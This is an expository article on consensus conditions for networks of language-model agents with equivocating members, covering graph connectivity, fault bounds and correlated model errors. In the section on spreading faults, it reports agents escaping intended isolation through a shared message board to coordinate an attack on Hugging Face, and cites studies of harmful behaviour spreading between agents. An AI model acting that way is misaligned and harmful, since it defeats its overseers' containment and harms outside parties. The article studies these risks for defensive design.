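# Graph conditions for outvoting an equivocating agent in a network of AI agents

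## Agents, links and members who tell different peers different things

A multi-agent system built on language models is a group of programs that work on a task by sending one another messages. Each program runs a model such as GPT or Claude with its own instructions and memory. Often the group has to agree on a single answer, such as a meeting time or a verdict on a piece of code. A faulty member can prevent this by giving a bad answer, or by giving different answers to different members, so that they reach different results even though each calculates correctly from what it received. Computer scientists have studied this second problem since about 1980, mostly as the Byzantine generals problem. They found that the honest members can sometimes still agree, depending on how many of them there are and who can send messages to whom.

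Such groups seldom run inside one program on one machine. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points to teams of robots controlled by language models. In other groups, the agents belong to different owners. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a professor's agent arrange a staff meeting with the agents of up to seven teaching assistants. Each agent worked from its owner's calendar, and all of them had to book the same half hour.

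### The system as a graph

A graph of such a system has a dot for each agent and an arrow for each link. An arrow from S to A means that A can receive messages from S. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, call S an in-neighbour of A, and A an out-neighbour of S. If every arrow is matched by one in the opposite direction, the graph is undirected and linked agents are simply neighbours. In a complete graph, every agent is a neighbour of every other agent.

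A path is a chain of distinct agents, each linked to the next. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram, 2022) gives an example with six agents, in which one path from agent 1 to agent 6 runs through 2 and 3 and another through 4 and 5. The two paths are disjoint, meaning that they share no agents except their endpoints. If agent 3 garbles what it passes on, agent 6 can still hear from agent 1 through 4 and 5. The connectivity of a graph is the smallest number of agents whose removal disconnects the graph. If those two paths were the only links among the six, the connectivity would be 2, because removing agents 2 and 4 isolates agent 1. A complete graph of n agents cannot be disconnected this way, and by convention its connectivity is n minus 1.

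*HELENA* (2026), a paper on choosing sparse communication patterns for language agents, divides time into rounds. In round t, each agent i receives the user's question, its own memory and a message $m_{j \to i}^t$ from every in-neighbour j, then produces its output. The subscript identifies both the sender and the receiver, and the set-up does not require S to send A and B the same text.

Most of the theory assumes that all messages from one round arrive before any agent acts in the next. Language agents don't keep to this by themselves, so somebody has to build the rounds into the system. *HyperAgent* (2025) runs each agent only after all its in-neighbours have responded. Chugh and colleagues tried a group chat that delivered every message to every agent in the same order, but the agents still failed to respond to each other's points, because one would begin writing its reply before the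 latest message had reached it.

### Equivocating agents and broadcasting liars

Suppose three agents, S, A and B, must decide by majority whether to accept a change to a program. A is for it, B is against it, and both say so. S tells A "yes" and tells B "no".

| | Vote of A | Vote of B | Vote of S, as received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's count | yes | no | yes | accept |
| B's count | yes | no | no | reject |

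Neither A nor B has made a mistake. Neither can see the message S sent to the other, so neither has reason to suspect that their counts differ. If S had been forced to send them both the same word, A and B would have counted the same three votes and reached the same result, whichever word S picked.

S in this example is an equivocating agent, meaning a faulty agent that may send different messages to different peers in the same round. A broadcasting liar is a faulty agent that may send any message but must send the same one to every neighbour. LeBlanc and colleagues call the equivocating agent "Byzantine" and the broadcasting liar "malicious", and note that every malicious agent is also Byzantine, but not the reverse. A network that withstands a given number of equivocating agents therefore withstands the same number of broadcasting liars. An honest agent follows the agreed procedure but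 may still be mistaken about the facts.

Papers on language models use "Byzantine" in different senses. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tests groups with "Byzantine" members, but its simulator makes each of those members send one message to all recipients, so they can lie but cannot tell different peers different things. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) allows inconsistent messages to different neighbours, and also counts as Byzantine an agent that follows the procedure but gets the answer wrong. A result about "Byzantine agents" in one of these papers may therefore not carry over to the other.

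Whether a designer has to guard against equivocation depends largely on the channel between agents. If agents broadcast by rador sense each other's positions, LeBlanc and colleagues think it natural to assume that all neighbours receive the same information. An agent that sends each neighbour a separate message can equivocate. Language agents mostly communicate this way. According to Chugh and colleagues, existing protocols such as A2A, a standard for messages between agents, offer only messages from one peer to another.

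Equivocation doesn't require bad intent. Pirani and colleagues associate inconsistent messages with attackers, and write that benign faults produce errors that are wrong but consistent. That seems too narrow a view of benign faults, since *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a broken input unit that puts a marginal signal on a wire, which some processors read as 0 and others as 1. In the meeting experiment, when Claude Opus 4.8 ran the professor's agent and GPT-5.4 the assistants', every run with three or more assistants failed. In some runs the messages went in circles, and in others different assistants received different times for the same meeting. The theory counts an agent that gives out two times for one meeting as equivocating, whatever its motives. Nobody had told the professor's agent to deceive anyone. It held a separate conversation with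 each assistant, and by default the model calls that wrote to one assistant had no access to what the others had said. When the agent had one shared context for all its conversations, nine of ten runs with seven assistants succeeded, up from none.

The definition of an honest agent is also stricter here than it looks. In the classical theory, an honest machine executes a precisely specified protocol, but Chugh and colleagues observe that honest language agents interpret ambiguous messages in ordinary language, so two of them can follow the same instructions and do different things.

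### Agreement, validity and being right

The honest agents reach agreement if they all end with the same value, or with values as close together as the task requires. Validity means that the agreed value lies within the range of the honest agents' starting values. Either condition is easy to meet alone. Agents can satisfy agreement by always answering zero, or validity by keeping their starting values. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (Liu, 2021) lists termination as a further condition, which requires every honest agent to eventually decide.

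Authors differ on how strict validity should be. Suppose three honest agents estimate a cost at 10, 12 and 15, and a liar says 90. LeBlanc and colleagues use the range rule, which requires the outcome to lie between the lowest and highest honest estimates, so 12.4 is acceptable but 40 is not. Berdoz and colleagues require the final value to be one that an honest agent proposed at the start, which allows 12 but rules out 12.4. The definition in Liu's survey restricts the outcome only when all the honest agents start with the same value, so in this example even 40 would be valid.

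None of these rules requires the agreed value to be true. If the real cost is 20, all three honest agents are too low, and the range rule excludes the correct answer even if the liar proposes it. LeBlanc and colleagues defend the rule using the example of a sensor network. If the working sensors all read within a narrow band, any value in the band is a reasonable estimate of what they are measuring. This assumes that the sensors are accurate, which no arrangement of links can ensure. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their method can guarantee only that every processor uses the same one.

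Berdoz and colleagues study agreement where there is no right answer. Each honest agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50 and has no reason to prefer one outcome over another. In real tasks, the outcome usually matters. In the meeting experiment, for example, the agents' owners had different calendars and partly different interests, so it mattered which time the agents agreed on, as well as whether they agreed.

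### When one trusted counter is enough

Many language-agent systems don't have this problem because they combine the agents' answers in one place. In HyperAgent, a single function collects all the answers after the last round, then takes a majority vote or a weighted combination, or lets one agent decide. If that function is trustworthy and reads each vote once, an equivocating agent can't send different votes to different recipients. In the example above, S would have to submit a single vote, and the count would have one result.

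Let F be the largest number of faulty agents the design must withstand. With a trusted counter, 2F+1 agents are enough for a yes-or-no question, because F+1 honest votes beat F dishonest ones. Schneider (1990), in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, likewise runs 2F+1 copies of a computer program and takes the majority output. His argument relies on the working copies all producing the same output, which they do because they are deterministic and process the same requests in the same order. Honest language agents are not guaranteed to produce the same output. Suppose five agents choose from a long list of options and two of them are faulty. If the three honest agents pick three different options and the two faulty ones both pick a fourth, the fourth wins with two votes. When the outputs are numbers, taking the median avoids this problem, as Schneider also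 mentions. The median of 2F+1 values always has at least one honest value at or below it and at least one at or above it, so it satisfies the range rule however much the honest agents disagree.

The vote counter needn't be a separate machine. Schneider describes a wing flap with 2F+1 actuators, built to move in the direction most of them push. A person who asks five agents a question and reads all five replies can also take the majority themselves, without considering the graph.

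Problems arise when nobody can fill this role. A single counter is a single point of failure, as Schneider notes, and in a group of agents the counter may well be one of the agents. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) object to designs in which one leader proposes the answer each round, because a faulty leader forces the group to start again with a new one. If the agents belong to different owners, there may be no leader they all trust.

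If each of seven assistants must enter the meeting in a calendar, whoever counts the votes must also announce the outcome seven times, and can announce it differently each time. When the agents in the meeting experiment wrote to each other one to one with shared contexts, they always communicated through the professor's agent. The assistants' agents could have written to each other but never did. The resulting graph is a star, which has connectivity 1 and gives no assistant a second path for finding out what the others heard.

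The shape of the graph begins to matter once several agents must each reach the decision and there is no announcer they all trust. *Holdout SGD* (2020) describes a scheme in which many computers train one model together and a committee of them votes on proposed changes. With a central server to count the votes, the scheme works as long as fewer than half of the computers are faulty. Without the server, the limit falls to fewer than a third, because a faulty voter can then send different votes to different computers, and the honest ones need an extra step to agree on a result.

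### Where the problem came from, and two ways to attack it

The problem arose at SRI International, a research institute in California, during work on SIFT, a fault-tolerant computer for aircraft. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) begins with processors that must keep their clocks in step. The natural method is to exchange readings and take some kind of average, but if a faulty processor reports different times to different processors, they compute different averages. The paper proved that it takes four processors in total to tolerate one faulty one. Before then, according to Lamport's later note on the paper, people generally assumed that three were enough.

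The name "Byzantine" came two years later, in the 1982 paper. Lamport had noticed that a rather minor problem about dining philosophers had won a great deal of attention because it came with a story, and he wanted a story for this one. In the paper, generals camped around a city must agree on a plan, and a treacherous commander orders one lieutenant to attack and the other to retreat, just as S does with A and B. According to Lamport's note on the paper, the generals were originally Albanian and became Byzantine after a colleague pointed out that Albanians might read it. The paper also extends the problem to groups in which some members can't reach each other directly, by treating the generals as nodes of a graph, with a link between two of them only if they can exchange messages.

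Most solutions since then fall into two families. In one, agents relay what others told them. A asks B what S said, and B reports hearing "no". With only three agents, A cannot tell whether S equivocated or B is lying about what S said. In a larger group with enough disjoint paths, the true reports outnumber the false ones, and the honest agents can all agree on who said what. LeBlanc and colleagues object that each agent must know about the network beyond its own neighbours, such as which independent paths exist, and that the computation tends to be heavy.

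In local filtering, each agent takes the numbers its neighbours sent, discards the most extreme ones, averages the rest with its own, and repeats. Agents don't compare the messages they receive, so A never discovers that S told B something else. The honest agents' values still converge over many rounds if enough honest information gets past the filters. Connectivity is a poor guide to which graphs allow this, so LeBlanc and colleagues introduced a different measure, robustness. Lee and colleagues have since adapted the approach to language models, whose answers are text and have no highest or lowest value to discard. In their version, each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself and discards up to F of those that score below its own, starting from the worst.

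## Setting the number of faulty agents to plan for

Every condition on a communication graph takes F, the number of faulty agents to withstand, as given, so the designer has to choose F before choosing the graph. The guarantee no longer holds if more than F agents are faulty, but setting F too high requires more agents and links than the task justifies and makes local filtering discard more honest messages.

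### Counting across the network or around each agent

The F-total bound allows at most F faulty agents in the whole network. The F-local bound allows at most F faulty agents among the neighbours of any honest agent, however many the network contains. Suppose six agents, numbered 1 to 6, form a ring in which each exchanges messages only with the two beside it, and agents 1 and 4 are faulty. Agents 2 and 6 are next to agent 1, and agents 3 and 5 are next to agent 4, so each honest agent has exactly one faulty neighbour. The faulty set is 1-local, but it is not 1-total because it has two members. If agents 1 and 3 were faulty instead, the set would not be 1-local, because both of agent 2's neighbours would be faulty.

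Any set of at most F agents is also F-local, so a graph that withstands F-local faults also withstands F-total ones. In a complete graph the two bounds are the same, because every honest agent is a neighbour of every faulty one. Meeting either bound does not guarantee that a particular graph withstands the faults. In the ring, for example, agents 1 and 4 separate agents 2 and 3 from agents 5 and 6, so if 1 and 4 are faulty they can stop the two pairs from ever agreeing.

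LeBlanc and colleagues add a third bound, on the faulty share of each honest agent's neighbours. With a limit of one quarter, an honest agent with four neighbours can have at most one faulty neighbour, and one with forty can have up to ten. They took the idea from models of social contagion, in which people adopt a new behaviour once more than a certain fraction of their contacts have.

All three are fixed limits. A theorem for F = 2 holds for any two faulty agents, even if they cooperate and know the whole network, but promises nothing if a third one fails. What a designer usually has is an estimate of how often agents fail. If n agents fail independently, each with probability p, the chance that more than F of them fail is

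$$P(\text{more than } F \text{ fail}) = \sum_{k=F+1}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The designer can raise F until this number is acceptably small. The trouble is the word "independently", which seldom describes language agents.

### Models that make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, looking at cases where both models in a pair were wrong. The two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, pairs matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture matched more often. More accurate models also matched more often,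 even when they came from different companies.

Some shared failure comes from the questions, because some wrong answers are tempting to any model. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by estimating, for each question, how strongly the other models in their sample of 38 tended toward the same wrong answer. They also measured the similarity of two models by how well a program could compress their writing together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar. Choosing dissimilar models therefore seems to help, but it doesn't make their failures independent.

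Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, a group about the size of a typical agent team. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. They all gave the same wrong label on 29 of the 51. Kohli deliberately included items that had divided the annotators, so some of the answers counted as wrong may be defensible.

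A standard formula turns the average correlation between errors, $\bar\rho$, into an equivalent number of independent voters:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Kohli's nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent voters. Correlation also reduces the number of independent votes that better models provide. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula, the three are worth 1.4 independent judges. Five smaller open-weight models were right only 66% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.20, which makes them worth 2.8 independent judges.

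Models also make correlated errors outside judging tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

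Correlation makes it more likely that many agents fail at once, even though the average number of failures stays the same, and F has to cover those cases. These studies measured wrong answers, not how often different models *equivocate* on the same task. An agent with a wrong answer will often tell everyone the same thing. A shared flaw could plausibly cause equivocation as well, since any agent set up like the professor's in the meeting experiment would have the same blind spot.

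### Faults that spread during a run

LeBlanc and colleagues define an agent as faulty if it departs from its update rule in even one round, so F must cover every agent that fails at any point in a run. Suppose agent 1 in the ring is the only faulty agent at first, and its messages lead agents 2 and 6 to misbehave. The total rises from one to three, but the faulty set is still 1-local. If agents 3 and 5 then misbehave too, agent 4 has two faulty neighbours and the set is no longer 1-local.

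How far a fault spreads depends on where it starts. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested six common agent frameworks by planting one outdated notice in the first agent's instructions. In five of them, every agent came to rely on the notice. In two frameworks with a central agent, an error that began at the centre reached every agent, while one that began at the edge reached 10% to 16% of them.

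The number of faulty agents to plan for, F, also depends on the number of links. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, gave six copies of Grok 4.3 two, four or five neighbours each and planted a false claim in one of them. The average number of neighbours that accepted it rose from 0.67 to 1.33 to 1.67. At every density, a third of the agents that heard the claim accepted it, so the extra links did harm only by exposing more agents. The agents had been told how reliable each source was and followed those figures in all 420 decisions, so the experiment is little guide to how gullible they would be without them. *Contagion Networks* (2026) also suggests that density matters. Agents from one model family influenced each other's preferences only weakly, but in a fully linked group the estimated influence was strong enough to grow instead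 of dying out. A designer who adds links to withstand a larger F may therefore make F larger.

*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) measured how many of an agent's ten peers had to endorse a claim before the agent was more likely than not to adopt it. A plausible claim needed three peers described as experts, or more than nine described as unreliable. If agents have such thresholds, an F-local bound below the threshold should stop a false claim from spreading. But agents instructed to be trusting adopted claims from a single peer, and the models were small and old (Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B). Claims also spread further in tightly clustered networks than in random ones with the same number of links. A false consensus survived the removal of the agents that had pushed it.

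Contact with other agents can also correct errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) passed answers along chains of three different models, and a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last.

These experiments tracked how claims and preferences spread, and an agent that accepts a false claim while following the agreed procedure is still honest. Rule-breaking can spread too. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, found that agents took harmful actions in 0–5% of normal tasks, but in 40–95% of cases where they inherited another agent's half-finished harmful work. They tested a single handover, so the result doesn't show how far the behavior would spread along a chain of agents. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), ordinary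 agents became more antisocial after playing competitive games, especially against malicious opponents.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines a large real case, in which OpenAI agents found a way to share a message board and used it to coordinate an attack on the company Hugging Face. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from each other, so the intended graph had no links, and a bound on faulty neighbours is of little use when the designer doesn't know which agents are neighbours.

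### Messages altered on the way

An honest sender can look like an equivocator if an attacker changes its messages in transit. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls some of the links and can change the messages on them, but cannot tamper with the agents. If S sends "yes" to both A and B, and the attacker changes B's copy to "no", A and B receive exactly what an equivocating S would have sent them.

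The theorems still apply if the designer counts S as faulty. That one fault covers every altered message from S, on any number of links. The designer can also count the receiver. If the attacker alters messages to B from four different senders, counting B adds one fault, rather than the four added by counting the senders. In general, tampering raises F by the smallest number of agents, beyond those already counted, needed to include an endpoint of every tampered link. But an agent counted this way loses its guarantee. Even if it is honest, it may end with a different answer from the rest, and its starting value no longer helps to define the range for validity.

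### Honest agents that are bad at the task

Researchers disagree about whether a weak agent is a faulty one. Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), who tested attacks on systems of four agents in *TAMAS*, treat agents with malicious instructions as compromised and call the others benign, whatever the quality of their work. Lee and colleagues count weak agents as faulty, so a network of seven agents with one liar and two weak agents has F = 3 instead of F = 1.

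The narrower count is enough for agreement alone, because a weak agent still follows the procedure. The wider count is meant to secure a correct answer as well, but it makes F hard to set, since an agent may be weak on one question and strong on the next. If every wrong judge in Kohli's experiment counted as faulty, F would have to be zero on 290 items and nine on 51 others. It seems better to reserve F for agents that may break the procedure and to deal with accuracy separately.

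### Choosing F for nine agents on three models

An example network has nine agents, three copies each of three models, all linked to one another and with no trusted counter. If faulty agents can equivocate, they must make up fewer than a third of the group, so F can be at most 2. The example assumes that each agent fails on 8% of tasks, roughly the error rate of the three leading judges tested by Hossain and colleagues. Wrong verdicts have to stand in here for failures of every kind.

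The table gives the chance that more than F agents fail on the same task, under three assumptions.

| F | All nine agents fail independently | Copies fail together, models independently | Copies fail together, models correlated as the judges were |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% | 22.1% | 11–17% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 22.1% | 11–17% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 1.8% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 0.03% | 1.8% | 6.7% |

The first column comes from the formula for independent failures. In the other two, agents fail in groups of three, so F = 2 is no better than F = 1, and F = 4 is no better than F = 3. The 6.7% is the share of pairs on which the judges' majority vote was wrong, which happens exactly when at least two of the three judges are wrong. The range of 11–17% for at least one failed model follows from that figure and the average error rate.

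Copies that always fail together are the extreme case. When Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same Qwen model with different random seeds, the correlation between their errors was only 0.36 to 0.39. Errors in exact copies are probably more correlated than that, but most systems should fall somewhere between the first column and the others.

If the main danger is agents failing independently, F = 2 is a reasonable choice, and more than two agents will be faulty on about 3% of tasks. If all the agents running one model can fail together, F has to be at least 3, and nine agents are too few. Adding more copies of the same three models wouldn't help, because one model would always run at least a third of the agents. The system would in effect still be three agents with one faulty, which is unworkable.

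Adding a fourth model solves this, since twelve agents, three on each model, can support F = 3. The designer can instead keep nine agents and F = 2 by using five models, with at most two agents on each. Covering one tampered link as well as a failed model raises F to 4, which requires thirteen agents on at least five models. If a trusted counter is available and the question is yes-or-no, the original nine agents are enough, since they can then support F = 4.

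These designs are meant for one equivocating model, so none of them covers two models failing together. Adding a model doesn't make that less likely, though the choice of model may. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 between those of leading models and small open-weight ones. The small models were also wrong far more often, so a designer who adds them for independence gives up some accuracy.

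## Graph conditions when agents can relay messages

The rule that fewer than a third of the agents may be faulty, which limited the nine agents to F = 2, applies to every graph in which faulty agents can equivocate. A graph with missing links must also meet a second condition. Dolev (1982), in *The Byzantine generals strike again*, proved that if all links run both ways and agents may pass on what others told them, the honest agents can always reach exact agreement if and only if

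$$n \geq 3F+1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \kappa \geq 2F+1,$$

where n is the number of agents and κ is the connectivity of the graph. For F = 1, that means at least four agents and a connectivity of at least 3. If a graph falls short on either count, no procedure can withstand everything that F faulty agents might do. Both thresholds are lower if faulty agents cannot equivocate, as Khan, Naqvi and Vaidya (2019) show in *Exact Byzantine Consensus on Undirected Graphs under Local Broadcast Model*.

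### Settling one vote among four agents

Lamport and colleagues break a group decision into smaller tasks. In each task, one agent, the sender, gives its vote to all the others. The honest receivers must all settle on the same value for that vote, and if the sender is honest, that value must be the one it sent. Once every agent has taken a turn as sender, all the honest agents hold the same list of votes, so any counting rule they fixed beforehand gives them the same result.

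Suppose there are four agents, S, A, B and C, and S is faulty. S tells A and B "yes" and tells C "no". A, B and C then each tell the other two what S said, and each takes the majority of the three values it holds.

| | Heard from S | Reports from the other two | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | B: yes, C: no | yes |
| B | yes | A: yes, C: no | yes |
| C | no | A: yes, B: yes | yes |

All three settle on "yes", including C, which heard "no". C can work out that S is faulty, since otherwise A and B would both be lying, which F = 1 rules out. A cannot tell whether S equivocated or C is lying, but it can settle on "yes" without knowing.

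The method also works when the sender is honest and a relay lies. If S tells everyone "yes" and C reports "no", A still has "yes" from both S and B. If S sends three different values, such as three days for a meeting, then A, B and C all hold the same three values, with no majority. They need a default for such cases, which they can also use when the sender stays silent.

The other three votes go through the same steps. If A is for the change and B and C are against it, every honest agent ends with the list yes, yes, no, no. Since they all see the same tie, a tie-breaking rule fixed in advance leads them to the same decision. The whole decision takes 36 messages, compared with 12 if each agent only tells the others its vote.

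One round of reports is not enough for F = 2. Suppose that S and another agent, D, are faulty in a group of seven. S tells three of the honest agents "yes" and two of them "no". D then reports "yes" to some and "no" to others, so some honest agents count four to two for "yes" while others count three all. Lamport and colleagues deal with this by treating each report as a vote to be settled in its own right. The agents check with one another what D reported before they count it. The checking goes F levels deep, and the number of messages needed to settle one vote is

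$$(n-1) + (n-1)(n-2) + \dots + (n-1)(n-2)\cdots(n-F-1).$$

This comes to 156 messages for seven agents and F = 2, and 108,384 for the thirteen agents that F = 4 requires. Later procedures need far fewer messages, and the total grows only polynomially with the number of agents. But no procedure can guarantee exact agreement in fewer than F+1 rounds, as Anand and Pappas (2026) note in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*.

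The theorem guarantees only that a suitable procedure exists. Agents that are told to agree, but not how, may not find one. When Anand and Pappas connected 15 honest agents running a small Llama model with a few faulty ones in a complete graph, the honest agents often failed to agree even though n was well above 3F+1.

### Why three agents are too few

Without C, the method fails. Suppose S is honest and tells A and B "yes", but B is faulty and tells A that S said "no". A must choose "yes", because S is honest and sent "yes". Now suppose S is faulty and B is honest. S tells A "yes" and B "no", and B truthfully reports the "no". A receives the same messages in both cases, so it must choose "yes" again. B has heard "no" from S and "yes" from A, and by the same reasoning it must choose "no" in case A is the liar. The two honest agents therefore disagree. A also cannot declare S faulty and ignore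 its vote. Dolev (1981) points out in *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment* that S may be honest, in which case A would be discarding a vote it has to accept.

Lamport and colleagues advise readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, because they had seen equally plausible proofs of false results. Fischer, Lynch and Merritt (1986), in *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems*, use a stricter argument that is almost as short. They suppose that three agents have a procedure that can withstand one fault, then copy each agent and join all six in a ring, in the order A, B, S, A′, B′, S′. Every agent still has one neighbour of each of the other two types, so it cannot tell from what it receives that it is not in a group of three. A, B and S start with "no", and the copies start with "yes".

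B and S receive the messages they would get in a group of three where only A was faulty. Both started with "no", so both must end with "no". In the same way, A′ and B′ could be in a group of three with a faulty S, so both must end with "yes". S and A′ are neighbours and could be in a group of three with a faulty B, so they must end with the same value. But S ends with "no" and A′ with "yes", so no such procedure can exist.

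The limit for larger groups follows from the three-agent case. If nine agents could reach agreement despite three faults, then three agents could each simulate three of the nine. One faulty agent would corrupt only three simulated agents, so the three agents could reach agreement despite one fault, which is impossible.

Settling for approximate agreement doesn't lower the limit. Lamport and colleagues consider generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of each other. If three generals could manage that despite one traitor, they could also settle a yes-or-no vote exactly, which the limit rules out. The sender would propose 1:00 for "yes" and 2:00 for "no". A receiver that got 1:10 or earlier would choose "yes", and one that got 1:50 or later would choose "no". A receiver with a time in between would copy the other's choice, or choose "no" if the other was also undecided. Two honest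 receivers' times would be at most ten minutes apart, so they could never start with opposite choices.

### Why connectivity 2F is too low

The ring of six agents from the discussion of F-local faults has more than enough members for F = 1, but it cannot guarantee agreement because its connectivity is only 2. The same limit applies to any graph with a connectivity of 2F or less.

Suppose removing 2F agents would split the graph into a left side and a right side with no links between them. Divide those 2F agents into two sets, P and Q, of F agents each. Everyone on the left votes "no", and everyone on the right and in Q votes "yes". The agents in P are faulty. They behave towards the left side as if everyone else had voted "no", and towards the right side as if everyone had voted "yes".

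P tells the left side that everyone voted "no", while Q passes on the "yes" votes from the right. Q has only F members, so the left side must consider that Q could be lying and every honest agent could have voted "no". Validity would then require "no", so the left side has to choose "no". The right side hears from P that everyone voted "yes", and from Q that the left voted "no". Again, Q could be lying and every honest agent could have voted "yes", so the right side chooses "yes". The two sides disagree even though Q was honest. Dolev adds that in the smallest case, four agents in a ring, it wouldn't help the agents to know that the liar is one of the two in the middle.

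Each agent therefore needs at least 2F+1 neighbours, since removing all of them would cut it off from the rest. The star that formed around the professor's agent cannot withstand any faults, because its outer agents have only one neighbour each.

### Sending copies over separate paths

If the connectivity is at least 2F+1, agents that are not neighbours can communicate as reliably as if they were. Menger's theorem guarantees that at least 2F+1 paths connect any two of them, with no relay on more than one path. The sender sends one copy of its message along each path, so F faulty relays can spoil at most F copies, and at least F+1 arrive intact. The receiver accepts the value that F+1 copies agree on. Once every pair of agents can communicate like this, the group can use the procedure for a complete graph.

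Adding a fifth agent, Z, linked to every agent in a ring of four (X, U, Y and W, in that order) raises the connectivity from 2 to 3, which is enough for F = 1. Suppose, as in an example of Dolev's, that Z is a faulty sender that sends one value to X and Y and another to U and W. X and Y are not neighbours, so X sends a copy of its report to Y through each of U, W and Z. Z can change the copy it carries, but the other two arrive intact. All four honest agents then have two reports of each value, and the same tie-breaking rule gives them the same result.

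A faulty relay may also invent copies and claim that they came by other routes. In Dolev's remedy, each relay adds to the message the name of the neighbour that sent it. An honest agent knows which neighbour that was, so every forged copy carries the name of at least one faulty agent. F faulty agents therefore cannot produce more than F copies whose listed routes have no agent in common. The receiver looks for F+1 copies that agree and have non-overlapping routes. It can't rely on a majority of all copies, because false copies can outnumber true ones.

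This rule also weakens LeBlanc and colleagues' objection that relaying requires knowledge of the wider network. Dolev showed that the same two thresholds suffice when agents know who the members are but not how they are linked. Each agent passes every message on to all its neighbours, and agents use the names of the relayers listed on each copy to tell which copies are independent. This produces many copies, because a complete graph of nine agents has 13,700 paths between any two agents. A designer who knows the graph can avoid most of this traffic by fixing 2F+1 paths for each pair in advance.

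### One-way links

Dolev's theorem assumes that linked agents can each write to the other. Language agents often work in a pipeline instead, where a planner writes to a coder and the coder writes to a reviewer, but nobody writes back. Tseng and Vaidya (2012), in *Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs*, found the exact condition for yes-or-no decisions on graphs with one-way links. For every choice of up to F agents as suspects, and every split of the other agents into two non-empty groups, at least one group must have F+1 disjoint paths to each member of the other. These paths must avoid the suspects and start from different agents.

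They also prove that this is equivalent to a condition on single links. For any set of up to F suspects, and any two non-empty groups of the remaining agents with no members in common, at least one group must receive messages directly from F+1 or more non-suspects outside that group. Some agents may be in neither group. If the condition fails, each group hears directly from at most F such agents, all of whom could be lying as far as the group can tell. The two groups can then end up with different answers, like the two sides of the graph in the connectivity proof.

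It follows that n must still be at least 3F+1 and every agent needs at least 2F+1 in-neighbours. In a simple pipeline, the first agent has no in-neighbours and the others have one each, so the pipeline cannot withstand even one fault. Extra forward links don't solve the problem. If the planner also writes directly to the reviewer, it can send the coder and the reviewer different plans. The reviewer can compare its plan with the coder's, but the coder never sees what the reviewer received.

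A one-way design can work if the agents making the decision can exchange messages among themselves. In an example by Tseng and Vaidya, four fully linked agents agree on a value and send it to a fifth, which takes the majority and sends nothing back. This withstands one fault. The design can include more listeners, as long as each hears from at least 2F+1 agents that have already settled on the value. The listeners' own votes never count, so the design suits systems where some agents make decisions and others only carry them out. Anand and Pappas state Dolev's connectivity condition for directed graphs, but this example shows that it doesn't apply to one-way links, since agreement is possible even though the fifth agent cannot reach any of the others.

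Another of Tseng and Vaidya's examples has two groups of seven agents, with every agent linked to all the others in its own group. Four one-way links run from the first group to the second, and four run back. With F = 2, neither group can reliably send the other a message, because that would take five separate links. The fourteen agents can still agree, because whichever two are faulty, at least three links between honest agents remain in at least one direction.

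The procedure that achieves this is very slow. Every agent must know the whole graph, and together they must try every possible set of suspects and every way of dividing the rest. The two groups of seven would have to try about 250,000 combinations, each taking several rounds. Adding a few links so that a simpler method works would take much less work.

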